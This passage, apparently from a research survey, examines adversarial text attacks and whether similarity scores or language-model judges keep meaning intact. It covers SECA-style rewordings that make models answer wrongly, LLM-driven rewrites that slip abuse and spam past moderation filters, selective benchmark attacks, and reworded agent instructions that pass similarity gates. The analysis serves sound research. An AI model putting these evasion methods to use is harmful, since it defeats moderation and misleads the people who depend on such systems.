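These surveys treat a text that looks altered as a weaker attack. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that this doesn't matter to many real attackers. Someone who posts abuse on a website wants to get it past a filter and have the target understand it, and loses nothing if the reader notices odd spelling.

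Chen and colleagues put three of an attacker's goals first: fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries. Small changes and good grammar are secondary, and an attacker should give them up when they conflict with those goals. Chen and colleagues also point out that most published attacks use film reviews and similar tasks, where real attackers have little to gain. They collected ten datasets on security problems such as spam, hate speech and fake reviews, and wrote a simple attack based on the typos and added words that real users rely on.

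Against a BERT classifier for hate speech, this simple attack succeeded 72% of the time with about 19 queries per text, while TextFooler succeeded 10% of the time with 78. The classifier returned only its decision, without confidence scores, which puts TextFooler at a disadvantage. People scored how well the harmful meaning survived, out of 2. On abusive texts, the simple attack scored 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. On fake reviews, the simple attack and TextFooler scored almost the same, at 1.78 and 1.71. None of the attacks did well against spam filters, where the simple attack succeeded on 1% to 7% of emails.

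*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) had made a similar point about plausibility. Spammers and social media users are more likely to misspell a word or put symbols inside it than to look up synonyms with word vectors.

Dyrmishi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from much the same starting point. Fake news and phishing emails are also meant for human readers, and they work only if readers believe them. One altered fake news story they discuss refers to "Donald Hobo", which may get past a detector but won't persuade anyone. They left misspelling attacks out of their survey because people spot them easily and a spell checker can undo them.

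Both sides agree that an attack must preserve the meaning, but they disagree on whether the text must also look natural. That depends on whether the reader is being deceived. A phishing email usually fails if it looks strange, whereas abuse still works. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that spam and fake news work better when they read fluently.

When attackers don't need to hide their edits, researchers can test directly whether readers still understand the message. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) did this for attacks on automated moderation systems in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*. They counted an attack as effective only if readers still recognised the harmful message, and readers did so more than 86% of the time.

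## Can a similarity score tell a valid replacement from an invalid one?

A minimum similarity score protects meaning only if valid edits score higher than invalid ones. Suppose one edit keeps a sentence's meaning and scores 0.90, while another reverses the meaning and scores 0.93. Any minimum that allows the first edit also allows the second, and a minimum of 0.92 allows only the second.

### Few candidates are synonyms in the right sense

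Chiang and Lee first examined 26,600 word replacements made by PWWS, the attack based on WordNet. The replacements came from 4,140 AG News items that PWWS had altered to fool a BERT classifier. Software guessed the sense of each original word in its sentence, and Chiang and Lee checked whether the replacement was a WordNet synonym for that sense.

Only 20.2% of the replacements were matched-sense synonyms. Another 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense, as when "around the world" became "around the cosmos", and 3.8% were other forms of the same word. (An appendix gives 16.2% instead of 20.2% for the same number of swaps.)

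They then looked at the candidates available to other attacks. For each word that TextFooler had changed in AG News, they collected 30 candidates from each of three sources. The table shows how many of the 30 were of each type, on average.

| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
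| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word left in | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Even with counter-fitted vectors, only about one candidate in 136 is a matched-sense synonym. The last column includes some very poor candidates, such as the counter-fitted neighbours "appliance" and "computers" for "team" in a headline about a private space flight.

Chiang and Lee consider nearly everything in that column invalid, which is too harsh. The same headline says that the team "sets" a launch date, and BERT suggests "announces", which fits well even though WordNet doesn't list it as a synonym of "set". Human ratings also suggest that the WordNet standard misses many good replacements. By that standard, TextFooler does far worse than PWWS, and only 0.8% of TextFooler's swaps on AG News are matched-sense synonyms. Yet in the survey by Hauser and colleagues, people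 accepted 24% of TextFooler's swaps and only 13% of PWWS's.

### What a limit on word vectors filters out

An attack can afford poor candidates if its constraints remove them. Chiang and Lee therefore tested whether cosine similarity between counter-fitted vectors separates matched-sense synonyms from other words. Two numbers describe how well a given minimum works:

- Precision is the share of accepted words that are valid.
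- Recall is the share of valid words that the minimum accepts.

Take the sentence "The critic has praised the film", with four candidates to replace "praised" and made-up similarities:

| Candidate | Cosine with "praised" | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| praises | 0.93 | no, wrong form |
| praising | 0.90 | no, wrong form |
| lauded | 0.86 | yes |
| extolled | 0.74 | yes |

A minimum similarity of 0.7 accepts all four words, so precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/2. A minimum of 0.8 accepts three, so precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2. At 0.88, only the two ungrammatical words pass, so precision and recall are both 0.

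Plotting precision against recall for every possible minimum gives a curve, and the area under it sums up the score's performance. A common way to calculate the area is to average the precision at each valid word. Here that is 1/3 at "lauded" and 2/4 at "extolled", for an area of 0.42. If the two valid words had the highest scores, the area would be 1. A score that carried no information would get about 0.5 if valid and invalid words were equally common, and Chiang and Lee use 0.5 as their baseline. (The worst possible score would still get about 0.31 with large groups of equal size, because precision rises to one half once every word is accepted.)

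They compared matched-sense synonyms with one type of invalid word at a time:

| Type of invalid word | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms for the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

Word similarity rejects antonyms almost perfectly, which is what counter-fitting was designed for. It also rejects unrelated words well, but it is much worse at separating the senses of a word, which all share one vector.

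### Why stricter limits favour the wrong word endings

The last figure is below 0.5 because other forms of a word tend to score higher than its synonyms. Raising the minimum score therefore removes synonyms first and leaves the attack with forms such as "praises" and "praising".

Chiang and Lee found this pattern in the output of TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler, which requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement. In one news item, it changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". The attack lets nouns and verbs replace each other, so only its grammar checker, LanguageTool, could have stopped these swaps.

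To test the grammar checker LanguageTool, Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News items in which it found no errors and changed the verbs by a rule designed to make them ungrammatical. For example, "Michael Phelps won the gold medal" became "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal". They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors, about 22% as many. News headlines leave out many small words, which may make them harder to check than ordinary prose.

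A wrong word ending usually changes the meaning less than a wrong synonym does. A classifier that assigns a news item a different topic because "market" became "marketed" has still made a mistake, but the mistake shows sensitivity to word endings rather than a failure to recognise synonyms.

### Sentence scores barely depend on the type of swap

Attacks use a sentence encoder to catch invalid replacements that the word limit allows. Chiang and Lee tested the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) on the same AG News items, at the positions where TextFooler had changed words. They replaced one to ten words per item, using one type of replacement at a time, and compared a 15-word window around the latest swap with the original.

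Similarity fell as more words were replaced, but the type of replacement made little difference. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored as high as synonyms for the right sense. Other forms of the same word scored highest. Even random common words kept the similarity above roughly 0.80, while attacks often set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower. Scores also varied widely around these averages. For any given number of replacements, the scores for valid and invalid words overlapped so much that no minimum could separate them.

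Comparing whole texts instead of windows made all the scores even higher. Two stronger encoders from the Sentence-BERT family behaved much like USE. Two small models trained only on human similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms better, although one of them has since been marked as outdated because of its poor sentence vectors. Neither the stronger encoders nor the small model that the A2T attack uses reliably distinguished the right sense of a word from the wrong one.

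### Second-order adversarial examples

If an encoder gives a high score to an edit that changes the meaning, the encoder's error may be counted as the classifier's. Morris gives an example from SNLI that pairs "Two bearded men sit side by side" with "Two men are sitting down". The classifier correctly predicted that the second sentence follows from the first. After an edit changed the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", the classifier predicted that the sentences contradict each other, which is also correct.

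USE gave the original and edited sentences a cosine similarity of 0.93. An attack with a minimum similarity of 0.9 would therefore count the edit as a success and record a classifier error, although the encoder made the mistake. Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example, as distinct from a first-order example, which keeps the meaning and fools the classifier.

In the averaging formula used earlier, similarity = 1 − k(1 − c)/n, a score of 0.93 with two of five words changed corresponds to c = 0.825. By this measure, the encoder places "women" close to "men" and "standing" close to "sitting", even though they are opposites.

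Morris measured how often a constraint lets each kind of example through by running two attacks:

- The first-order attack replaces words with WordNet synonyms until the classifier's answer changes.
- The second-order attack ignores the classifier. It replaces at least three words with WordNet antonyms and succeeds if the similarity score stays above the minimum.

Both attacks also use the language model GPT-2 to reject words that are less than about one-seventh as likely as the original.

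Lowering the minimum similarity makes both attacks succeed more often. The constraint robustness curve plots the first-order success rate against the second-order rate as the minimum changes. A good constraint admits many first-order examples before it admits many second-order ones, so its curve rises steeply at the start. Morris scores the curve by dividing the area under it by the product of the two attacks' highest success rates. In his illustration, the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 0.7 and 0.3, so the score is 0.105/(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5. Any straight diagonal also scores 0.5.

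He compared USE with BERTScore, which matches texts token by token, on three datasets and three classifiers per dataset. These are the averages over the classifiers:

| Dataset | BERTScore | USE |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| SST-2 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| MR | 0.41 | 0.43 |

USE scored higher in all nine settings, though only by 0.383 to 0.382 for BERT on MR. The nine results aren't fully independent, because the second-order attack doesn't involve the classifier. Morris concludes that USE is an effective constraint and BERTScore is almost useless, but he notes that neither scored especially well. On the two film review datasets, USE scored below 0.5 in five of the six settings.

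### Why BERTScore did better on paraphrases

Before running the attacks, Morris tested the same two measures on pairs of texts known to have the same or different meanings. The next table gives the chance that a random pair with the same meaning scores higher than a random pair with different meanings, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Pairs | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions from the website Quora | 0.827 | 0.764 |
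| PAWS, whose pairs share most of their words | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| SNLI sentences with synonyms or antonyms swapped in | 0.635 | 0.710 |

BERTScore did better on the two sets that most resemble adversarial texts, so its poor result in the attacks is surprising. Morris suggests that BERTScore is better at detecting changes of one or two words and that USE is better once more words have changed. This is plausible because the swaps in the SNLI set affected 10% to 50% of the words, often only one or two in a sentence of about eight, while the second-order attack had to change at least three.

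The range of minimum scores may also have affected the results. Morris used the same range for both measures, 0.75 to 1 on SNLI and MR, although he notes that BERTScore generally gives lower scores. The experiment may therefore have tested stricter minimums for BERTScore than for USE.

### How far the two studies disagree

Chiang and Lee found USE insensitive to invalid swaps, while Morris found it fairly effective. Much of the difference comes from how many words each experiment changed.

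Chiang and Lee compared synonyms and antonyms at the same number of swaps, whereas in Morris's test the first-order attack could stop after one synonym and the second-order attack needed three antonyms. Suppose an encoder treats every replacement alike, with c = 0.825. In a 20-word review, one synonym gives a similarity of 0.991 and three antonyms give 0.974. A minimum of 0.98 accepts the synonym and rejects the antonyms, so an encoder that can't distinguish synonyms from antonyms could do well on Morris's test just by responding to the number of changed words.

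Two other differences would have made USE perform worse in Morris's experiment. He encoded whole texts, which usually gives higher scores than encoding a short window. His attack also searched for the antonyms that kept the similarity highest, while Chiang and Lee picked replacements at random.

Morris's own SNLI test is closest to their design because it replaced the same share of words with synonyms as with antonyms. USE's result on that test was 0.635, not far above guessing. The two papers therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. USE scores depend on how many words changed, but only weakly on whether the changes preserved the meaning.

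Morris also found that, at any given minimum, first-order examples were more than twice as common as second-order ones. He takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples are real classifier errors, but the ratio can't establish what share of an attack's successes are valid. The three-word rule often made the second-order attack impossible, because many short sentences don't contain three words with suitable antonyms. An attack can also change the meaning without using an antonym, as the swaps from PWWS show.

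Morris supports his reading with human studies in which, he writes, people judged that meaning was preserved about 65% of the time. That number may come from TextFooler's average rating of 3.28 out of 5, which is 66% of the maximum but doesn't mean that 66% of the texts kept their meaning.

### Negation and antonyms in newer encoders

Newer encoders still make similar mistakes. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested 29 of them on sentences whose meaning they had changed in a controlled way. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph, and generates a new sentence from it. Two annotators checked 200 of the new sentences and agreed that nearly all had changed meaning.

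Each encoder then scored how similar the original was to the altered sentence and to a true paraphrase. The altered sentence scored at least as high as the paraphrase in 31% of cases when the change was an antonym, 29% when it was a negation and 21% when it was a swap of two participants' roles, as in "the tiger bites the snake" for "the snake bites the tiger".

These comparisons were difficult partly because of the wording. In one example, the altered sentence only added "don't" to "you need to get somebody like Warren to do it", while the paraphrase was "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it". A score that mostly reflects shared words will be higher for the altered sentence than for the paraphrase. Most encoders did much better on the paraphrases from PAWS, which share most of their words with the original.

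Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the two effects. The study measured word overlap as the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Instructions that reversed the original had an overlap of about 0.72, because a reversal often changes only a word or two. Faithful restatements in new words had an overlap of about 0.06. In 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, every reversal had a higher similarity score than every restatement.

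The results were far better when reversals and paraphrases had the same overlap, about 0.72. The two best encoders then gave the paraphrase the higher score in 79% to 90% of comparisons. This test is closer to a word-swapping attack, where valid and invalid edits both keep most of the original words. A good recent encoder may therefore be a better constraint than USE.

Choosing a minimum similarity score remains difficult because the best one depends on the overlap. It differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between the high-overlap and low-overlap pairs. Frias also tested five minimums found in existing software, from 0.30 to 0.95. At these minimums, the average of an encoder's accuracy on valid pairs and its accuracy on invalid pairs never exceeded 70%, and the median was 52.5%.

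One system in the study was meant to stop rewording from changing the meaning of an AI agent's instructions. With a minimum cosine similarity of 0.60, it accepted all 56 harmful changes, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which scored 0.9608. A stricter minimum wouldn't have fixed the problem, because the harmful changes scored between 0.832 and 0.9997 and the faithful rewordings between 0.869 and 0.993. The study used only ten pairs of each type per task and a single annotator, so its exact percentages are uncertain.

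A long sentence makes a single reversal even harder to detect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the SONAR encoder and a 44-word sentence about university grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while a negation gave 0.98. The averaging model also predicts a higher score for the negation if it adds only "not", because two added words move the vector further than one.

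Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, found a similar effect of length across 14 encoders. They gave each encoder a text in another language and two English versions, one correct and one with a changed meaning, and checked which English version scored higher. Shared words give less of an advantage when the texts being compared are in different languages. Accuracy was about 15% to 16% lower for paragraphs in which one sentence had changed than for single sentences.

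Negation was the easiest change to detect in that test, while antonyms and swapped roles were harder. In *Sentence Smith*, negation was almost as hard to detect as antonyms. The wording of the paraphrases may explain some of the difference, since the alternative to a negated sentence in *Sentence Smith* was a paraphrase that used different words.

The results also vary between encoders. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, inserted either "not" or an article such as "the" at random places in a sentence. A good encoder should respond more to "not". A Dutch model did so clearly on short descriptions of job skills, with only 2% overlap between the two sets of scores. With FastText, an older method, sentences with an added "not" stayed closer to the original than those with an added article. Many insertions made the sentence ungrammatical, so the test doesn't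 measure the effect of negation alone.

Researchers have tried to correct the problem with further training. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains encoders on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model, and *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) proposes adding a component to make existing vectors more sensitive to negation. An attack could use such an encoder in place of USE, but sensitivity to "not" wouldn't by itself prevent the attack from choosing a synonym for the wrong sense of a word.

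### Changed numbers

Changing "2%" to "20%" can matter as much as adding "not", and encoders handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 13 encoders could match a question to the right one of two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the wrong one a 5% stake.

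The encoders chose correctly 54% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. Those built from large language models did slightly better than the older type (56% vs. 51%). Number format also affected accuracy. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large open encoder, got 70% right when the numbers had a percent sign but only 52% when they were four-digit whole numbers. This task is harder than noticing that a number has changed, because the encoder must also represent what "over 15%" means.

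Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, avoided that difficulty by comparing short phrases such as "2 meters" and "7 meters". They checked whether 24 encoders gave higher similarities to measurements that were closer in size. Overall, the encoders ranked 68% of pairs correctly, and the best reached 75%. Newer and larger models had no clear advantage.

Shared digits explain many of the errors. Two popular encoders placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because both numbers end in ".5". For most of the models, similarity tracked the characters two numbers shared more closely than it tracked their values. An attack that changes one digit of a long number would therefore tend to keep a high similarity score.

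Opitz and Michail also tested whether the vectors contained the right information but cosine similarity failed to use it. They trained a formula that could give more weight to the most useful entries in the vectors. On new examples, the average rank correlation with the true distances rose only from 0.33 to 0.36, so a better way of comparing the same vectors would probably not help much.

### Similar questions that need different answers

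Semantic caches show how often a high similarity score is wrong in ordinary use. A semantic cache saves computing time by storing a chatbot's answers and reusing one when a new question is similar enough to an earlier question. If the two questions need different answers, the user gets the wrong answer.

In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied attackers who plant false answers in a cache, but they also tested ordinary prompts from three public collections. They matched each prompt to the most similar earlier prompt and reused that prompt's answer if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90. They counted a match as valid if the collection listed the two prompts as equivalent.

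| Collection | Prompts | Valid matches at 0.90 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 63,796 | 15.8% |
| Search queries | 60,000 | 14.2% |
| Classification tasks | 45,000 | 53.3% |

At least five in six matches from the first two collections were therefore invalid. The figures don't transfer directly to adversarial texts, because the matched texts were separate prompts rather than edited copies of one another. The scores also came from a small version of the E5 encoder, which tends to score even unrelated texts highly, so a minimum score of 0.90 is less strict than it would be with many other encoders. But with the same encoder and minimum score, the share of valid matches still ranged from 14% to 53% across the three collections.

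## Can a language model replace the similarity threshold?

An attack can prompt a language model to judge whether the original and edited texts mean the same thing, instead of comparing their vectors. The reply can be a yes or no, or a score. The attack then keeps only the edits that pass, as it would with a minimum cosine similarity.

An encoder compresses each text separately before comparison, while a language model processes the two together, so one changed word can decide the answer. *From Insight to Exploit* gives an example of two opposite sentences, one calling a project "a complete success" that beat expectations and the other calling it "a complete failure" that fell short of them. USE gave the pair a cosine similarity of 0.82 and BERTScore gave it 0.96, while GPT-4o rated it 1 out of 10.

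Encoders also handle changed numbers poorly. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out that asking for p in "24 = 2p" and in "24 = 3p" would count as similar questions, although the answers are 12 and 8. A language model should also be better at rejecting synonyms for the wrong sense, such as "broke" for "poor" in "poor service", but this is an expectation, not a measured result.

### How SECA searches for a rewording

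SECA, short for Semantically Equivalent and Coherent Attacks, rewords a multiple-choice question so that a language model picks a wrong answer. In one case it changed "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" to "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" The target model had answered the original correctly, but it chose 8 for the reworded version, with the explanation that doubling 8 gives 24.

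Let x be the original question, x′ the rewording and y* the letter of a chosen wrong answer, usually the wrong option that the model already finds most likely. SECA looks for the x′ that solves

maximise log P(y* | x′), subject to E(x, x′) = 1 and x′ ∈ X.

P(y* | x′) is the probability that the target model gives the wrong letter. E is a yes-or-no test of equivalence, which a language model called the checker carries out. It equals 1 only if all five of these conditions hold:

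- Each question follows from the other.
- The rewording adds no information beyond the original question and its answer options.
- It leaves out nothing essential.
- It keeps the original meaning.
- It has the same correct answer.

The general definition of an attack assumes that the correct answer stays the same if the changed text is close enough to the original. The last condition requires the model to check the answer directly, and the model's instructions include the correct answer to the original question.

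X is the set of coherent questions. SECA treats every question from the proposer, another language model, as coherent without testing it during the search.

Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The proposer, GPT-4.1 Nano, writes three rewordings of each of the three current candidates. Its instructions vary at random so that it doesn't keep producing the same sentence.
2. The target model computes the probability of the wrong letter for each rewording. SECA drops those that don't beat the best candidate so far.
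3. The checker, GPT-4.1 Mini, compares each remaining rewording with the original question and removes any that fail the test.
4. The three most damaging candidates, old or new, go into the next round.

The search runs for up to 30 rounds, so it can try up to 270 rewordings. The checker costs more per query than the proposer, so it checks only the rewordings that have already proved damaging. It compares each one with the original question, so small changes can't add up unnoticed as they can in TextFooler.

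### How often SECA succeeds

Liang and colleagues took questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and kept the 347 for which all seven target models favoured the correct answer. An attack succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and then gave an explanation that GPT-4.1 classified as false or unfaithful to the question.

The models' outputs varied randomly between tries. The main results count a question as a success if at least one of 30 tries succeeded, but the paper also gives figures for a single try. The table shows simple averages over its 16 subjects.

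| Target model | Original, 1 try | SECA, 1 try | Original, 30 tries | SECA, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 4% | 23% | 47% | 81% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 7% | 29% | 56% | 83% |
| Llama 2, 13B | under 1% | 6% | 11% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | under 1% | 17% | 7% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0% | 13% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | under 1% | 18% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1% | 25% | 5% | 35% |

Much of the 83% for the larger Llama 3 model comes from asking 30 times, since the unedited questions reached 56%. For GPT-4o mini, rewording accounts for nearly all the effect. In a smaller test on GPT-4, rewording raised the 30-try rate from 6% to 34%.

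SECA's questions were about as fluent as the originals, as measured by GPT-2 perplexity, but they were usually longer and used more varied words. Liang and colleagues suggest that the added length and variety may obscure the questions' meaning.

### Can the search fool the checker?

Liang and colleagues report an equivalence error of zero for SECA's final questions. They measured it with the same checker that had filtered the questions, so a result of zero was almost guaranteed.

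The checker never rejected a pair that either of two human annotators accepted, but one annotator rejected 23% of the pairs the checker had accepted, and the other rejected 32%. (These figures fit a sample in which the checker accepted 31 of 52 pairs and the annotators rejected 7 and 10 of those 31.) If the annotators would reject the same shares of SECA's successful attacks, its 28% success rate against GPT-4o mini would fall to between 19% and 21%.

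The share of invalid rewordings could well be higher among successful attacks, because the search favours the checker's mistakes. In a made-up example, 90 of 100 rewordings keep the question's meaning, and the checker accepts them all. The other ten change it, and the checker wrongly accepts three, so 97% of the accepted rewordings are valid. If the valid rewordings make the target model err 2% of the time, and the invalid ones change its answer 60% of the time because a different answer is now correct, each group produces 1.8 successes on average. Half of the successes are then second-order adversarial examples, which fool the similarity test instead of the target model.

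The more changed questions the search submits, the more likely the checker is to wrongly accept at least one. If the checker wrongly accepts 5% of changed questions and the search submits 20, that chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The changes can be subtle. The paper's example of a search in progress starts with "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" and ends with "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?" Most readers would expect the same answer to both, but the second question replaces "wild" with "historical".

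*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* adapted SECA to questions about a supplied passage and tried it on newer models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether each rewording was equivalent. Against GPT-5 mini, the attack succeeded on about a quarter of the questions in two of the three datasets and on 70% in the third, whose passages deliberately contradict common knowledge.

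Two annotators checked 150 examples from that study and rejected 19% and 11% of the pairs that the judge had accepted. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 between the judge and one annotator, 0.64 between the judge and the other, and 0.63 between the two annotators. The judge therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, so part of the disagreement reflects how hard it is to say when two questions are equivalent.

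Some of the study's sample attacks are debatable in this way. One changed "Who are the competitors of Hercules Capital?" to "Which companies compete with Hercules Capital and belong to the same industry?" The passage lists only kinds of competitor, such as banks and investment funds. The target model replied that it couldn't answer, which is a reasonable response to a request for particular companies. Another attack replaced the "initial suspected cause" of an earthquake with the "leading theory" about it. The passage names the fault that experts first suspected, but also reports that they later disagreed.

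Language models also sometimes disagree with people about whether ordinary texts mean the same thing. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a language model scored sets of five answers by how many meant the same thing. Its score matched the human one exactly in 66% of cases and was within one point in 91%. No attack had searched for answers that would mislead the model, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it would score answers found by such a search.

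### Scoring similarity from 1 to 10

*From Insight to Exploit* uses a scale instead of a yes-or-no test. Its main attack, Dynamic Deceptor, gives separate jobs to several copies of a language model:

- One explains why the target model classified the text as it did.
- One turns that explanation into instructions for a rewrite.
- One writes the new text.
- One scores its similarity to the original from 1 to 10.

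If the new text scores too low or fails to fool the target, the attack revises the instructions and tries again, up to eight times. Static Deceptor, a version that needs less computation, leaves out the first two jobs.

The minimum score is meant to work like a dial, with higher settings giving closer texts and fewer successes. The study compared minimums of 5 and 7:

| Text to disguise | GPT-4o, minimum 5 | GPT-4o, minimum 7 | Llama 3 70B, minimum 5 | Llama 3 70B, minimum 7 |
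|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 48% | 52% | 63% | 41% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 95% | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Toxic comments | 73% | 69% | 88% | 80% |
| Fake news claims | 71% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The paper describes the attack as consistently successful across these settings, but the stricter minimum cut Llama's success on spam by about a third. For GPT-4o, the effect is hard to distinguish from chance, because its main results, also with a minimum of 7, were each about 6 points higher than in this comparison, at 75% on toxic comments and 65% on fake news.

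Llama never gave a score of 3, 4 or 5. It scored dissimilar texts 1 or 2 and similar texts 6 or higher. Any minimum score from 3 to 6 therefore has the same effect, which makes the scale close to a yes-or-no test.

A high similarity score doesn't mean that the original label is still correct. In one example, an offensive tweet called someone "this bitch" and rated them a 6 out of 10. The writing model, which was instructed to remove any offensive language, changed it to "this person is a 6". The classifier labelled the new tweet as not offensive, and many readers would agree. *From Insight to Exploit* acknowledges that its hateful and toxic texts became less aggressive. The success rates of up to 99% on these tasks probably include many rewritten texts that the classifier labelled correctly.

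The same problem affects the fake news claims. The attack changed one false claim, that a congressman was "responsible for" a federal loan guarantee, to say that he "supported" it. This weaker claim could be true even though the original was false.

Manual inspection found other errors by the judge. Llama gave high scores to short rewrites that kept only fragments of the original, and to some fake news attacks that inserted a fictional scenario. In a spam example, a message about a "customer service announcement" became one about changes to a monthly bill. USE gave this pair a similarity of only 0.29, so even a loose encoder limit would have rejected it. The study defends the rewrite because it would still get the reader to call the number. That may be all a spammer needs, but the two messages don't mean the same thing.

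### Cost and the wording of the question

Checking similarity with a language model is much slower and more expensive than computing a cosine. SECA took about two minutes per question on four graphics cards. Dynamic Deceptor cost about 7 cents per text with GPT-4o, and Static Deceptor 1.5 cents. Those prices cover all the model calls, including the similarity check.

Attacks that try thousands of small edits can't afford such a check on each one, which is why *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* put a cosine filter in front of it. Even with the strictest filter, a minimum of 0.99, the language model rejected 75% of the apparent successes against a small Gemma model and 80% against a small Llama model. (The paper lists 60% and 67%, but those are shares of all the questions tried.)

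A smaller judge model may be enough for some tasks. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, at judging whether an answer matched a reference answer. Their accuracy differed by 1.4% on average, and the smaller model was usually stricter. Using the smaller model would take less compute, but an attack would exploit its weaknesses much more than this comparison did.

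Results also depend on what the judge's instructions count as equivalent, so two attacks can both be described as preserving "semantic equivalence" while working under different limits. SECA's checker must reject any information that goes beyond the original question and its options, while the later study's judge may accept new information if it is important to the question and doesn't contradict it. The later judge's instructions also say to keep technical terms consistent and to reject a question that asks for ratios when the original asked for percentages.

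An attack can also combine a similarity threshold with yes-or-no checks. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked fact-checking systems with rewritten claims. Each rewrite had to reach a minimum similarity score and pass one check that its core assertion was unchanged and another that it was coherent. With at most ten queries per claim, the attack fooled modern systems on 20% to 40% of claims. Older word and character attacks succeeded on at most 3.9%, but they were at a disadvantage because they had to develop their edits on substitute models.

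Using both tests makes sense because they miss different errors. A similarity score can catch a rewrite that tells a different story, as the spam message did, and the yes-or-no check can catch a one-word change that reverses the meaning. However, using both also rules out some valid rewordings that share few words with the original.

### Benchmark attacks that keep the older limits

Many attacks on language models still rely on the older measures. *RL-ATTACK* (2026), for example, reports USE similarity and the share of tokens changed.

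Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, used TextAttack's versions of BAE, which replaces or inserts words, and DeepWordBug, which misspells them. They tried to lower one model's score on a benchmark without changing its competitors' scores. Such an attack could change which model appears to be the best.

The attacks covered 285 MMLU questions and changed the question or the instructions, but never the answer options. Each run targeted one of three models: Mistral, Qwen2 or Llama 3.1. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the two models that were not the target listed in that order.

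| Target (accuracy before) | BAE, target | BAE, other two | DeepWordBug, target | DeepWordBug, other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (59%) | −12 | −6, −5 | −12 | −2, −4 |
| Qwen2 7B (74%) | −22 | −8, −9 | −15 | −4, −5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (69%) | −16 | −6, −5 | −8 | −1, 0 |

The paper says the gaps between the target and the other models are rarely above 5 points, but all six gaps in these results are larger. Qwen2 fell from first place to second when BAE targeted it, with 52% against Llama's 60%.

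Dubrovsky and colleagues then added their own constraint, which accepts an edit only if the target model answers wrongly and the other models still answer correctly. When BAE targeted Mistral, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2's stayed at 74% and Llama's rose from 69% to 71%. Some of the larger drops in the paper, including one of 37 points for Llama, are differences between accuracy on a set of chemistry questions and accuracy on all 285 questions, so they don't measure the effect of the attack.

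The attack could also reverse the ranking of models from the same family. With the added constraint, BAE lowered the score of an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model from 69% to 59%, while the 3-billion version scored 60%. The gap between 59% and 60% is only about three questions.

Dubrovsky and colleagues call their edits semantically valid, but people accepted only 3% of BAE's swaps in the survey by Hauser and colleagues, which gives reason to doubt that claim. Some edits in the Dubrovsky study also changed the instructions, for example by turning "Answer:" into "note". The models could produce only one token, and any reply without a valid letter counted as wrong, so an edit could lower the score just by disrupting the answer format.

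The added constraint, that the other two models must give the original answer, was meant to make the attack selective, but it also offers some protection against edits that change the correct answer. After such an edit, those models would probably miss the original answer too. The constraint therefore indirectly tests whether that answer still holds, without asking any model to judge equivalence. The test is weaker if the models remember the question from their training data, which Dubrovsky and colleagues consider possible for MMLU, because a model could then give the original answer even when it is no longer correct.

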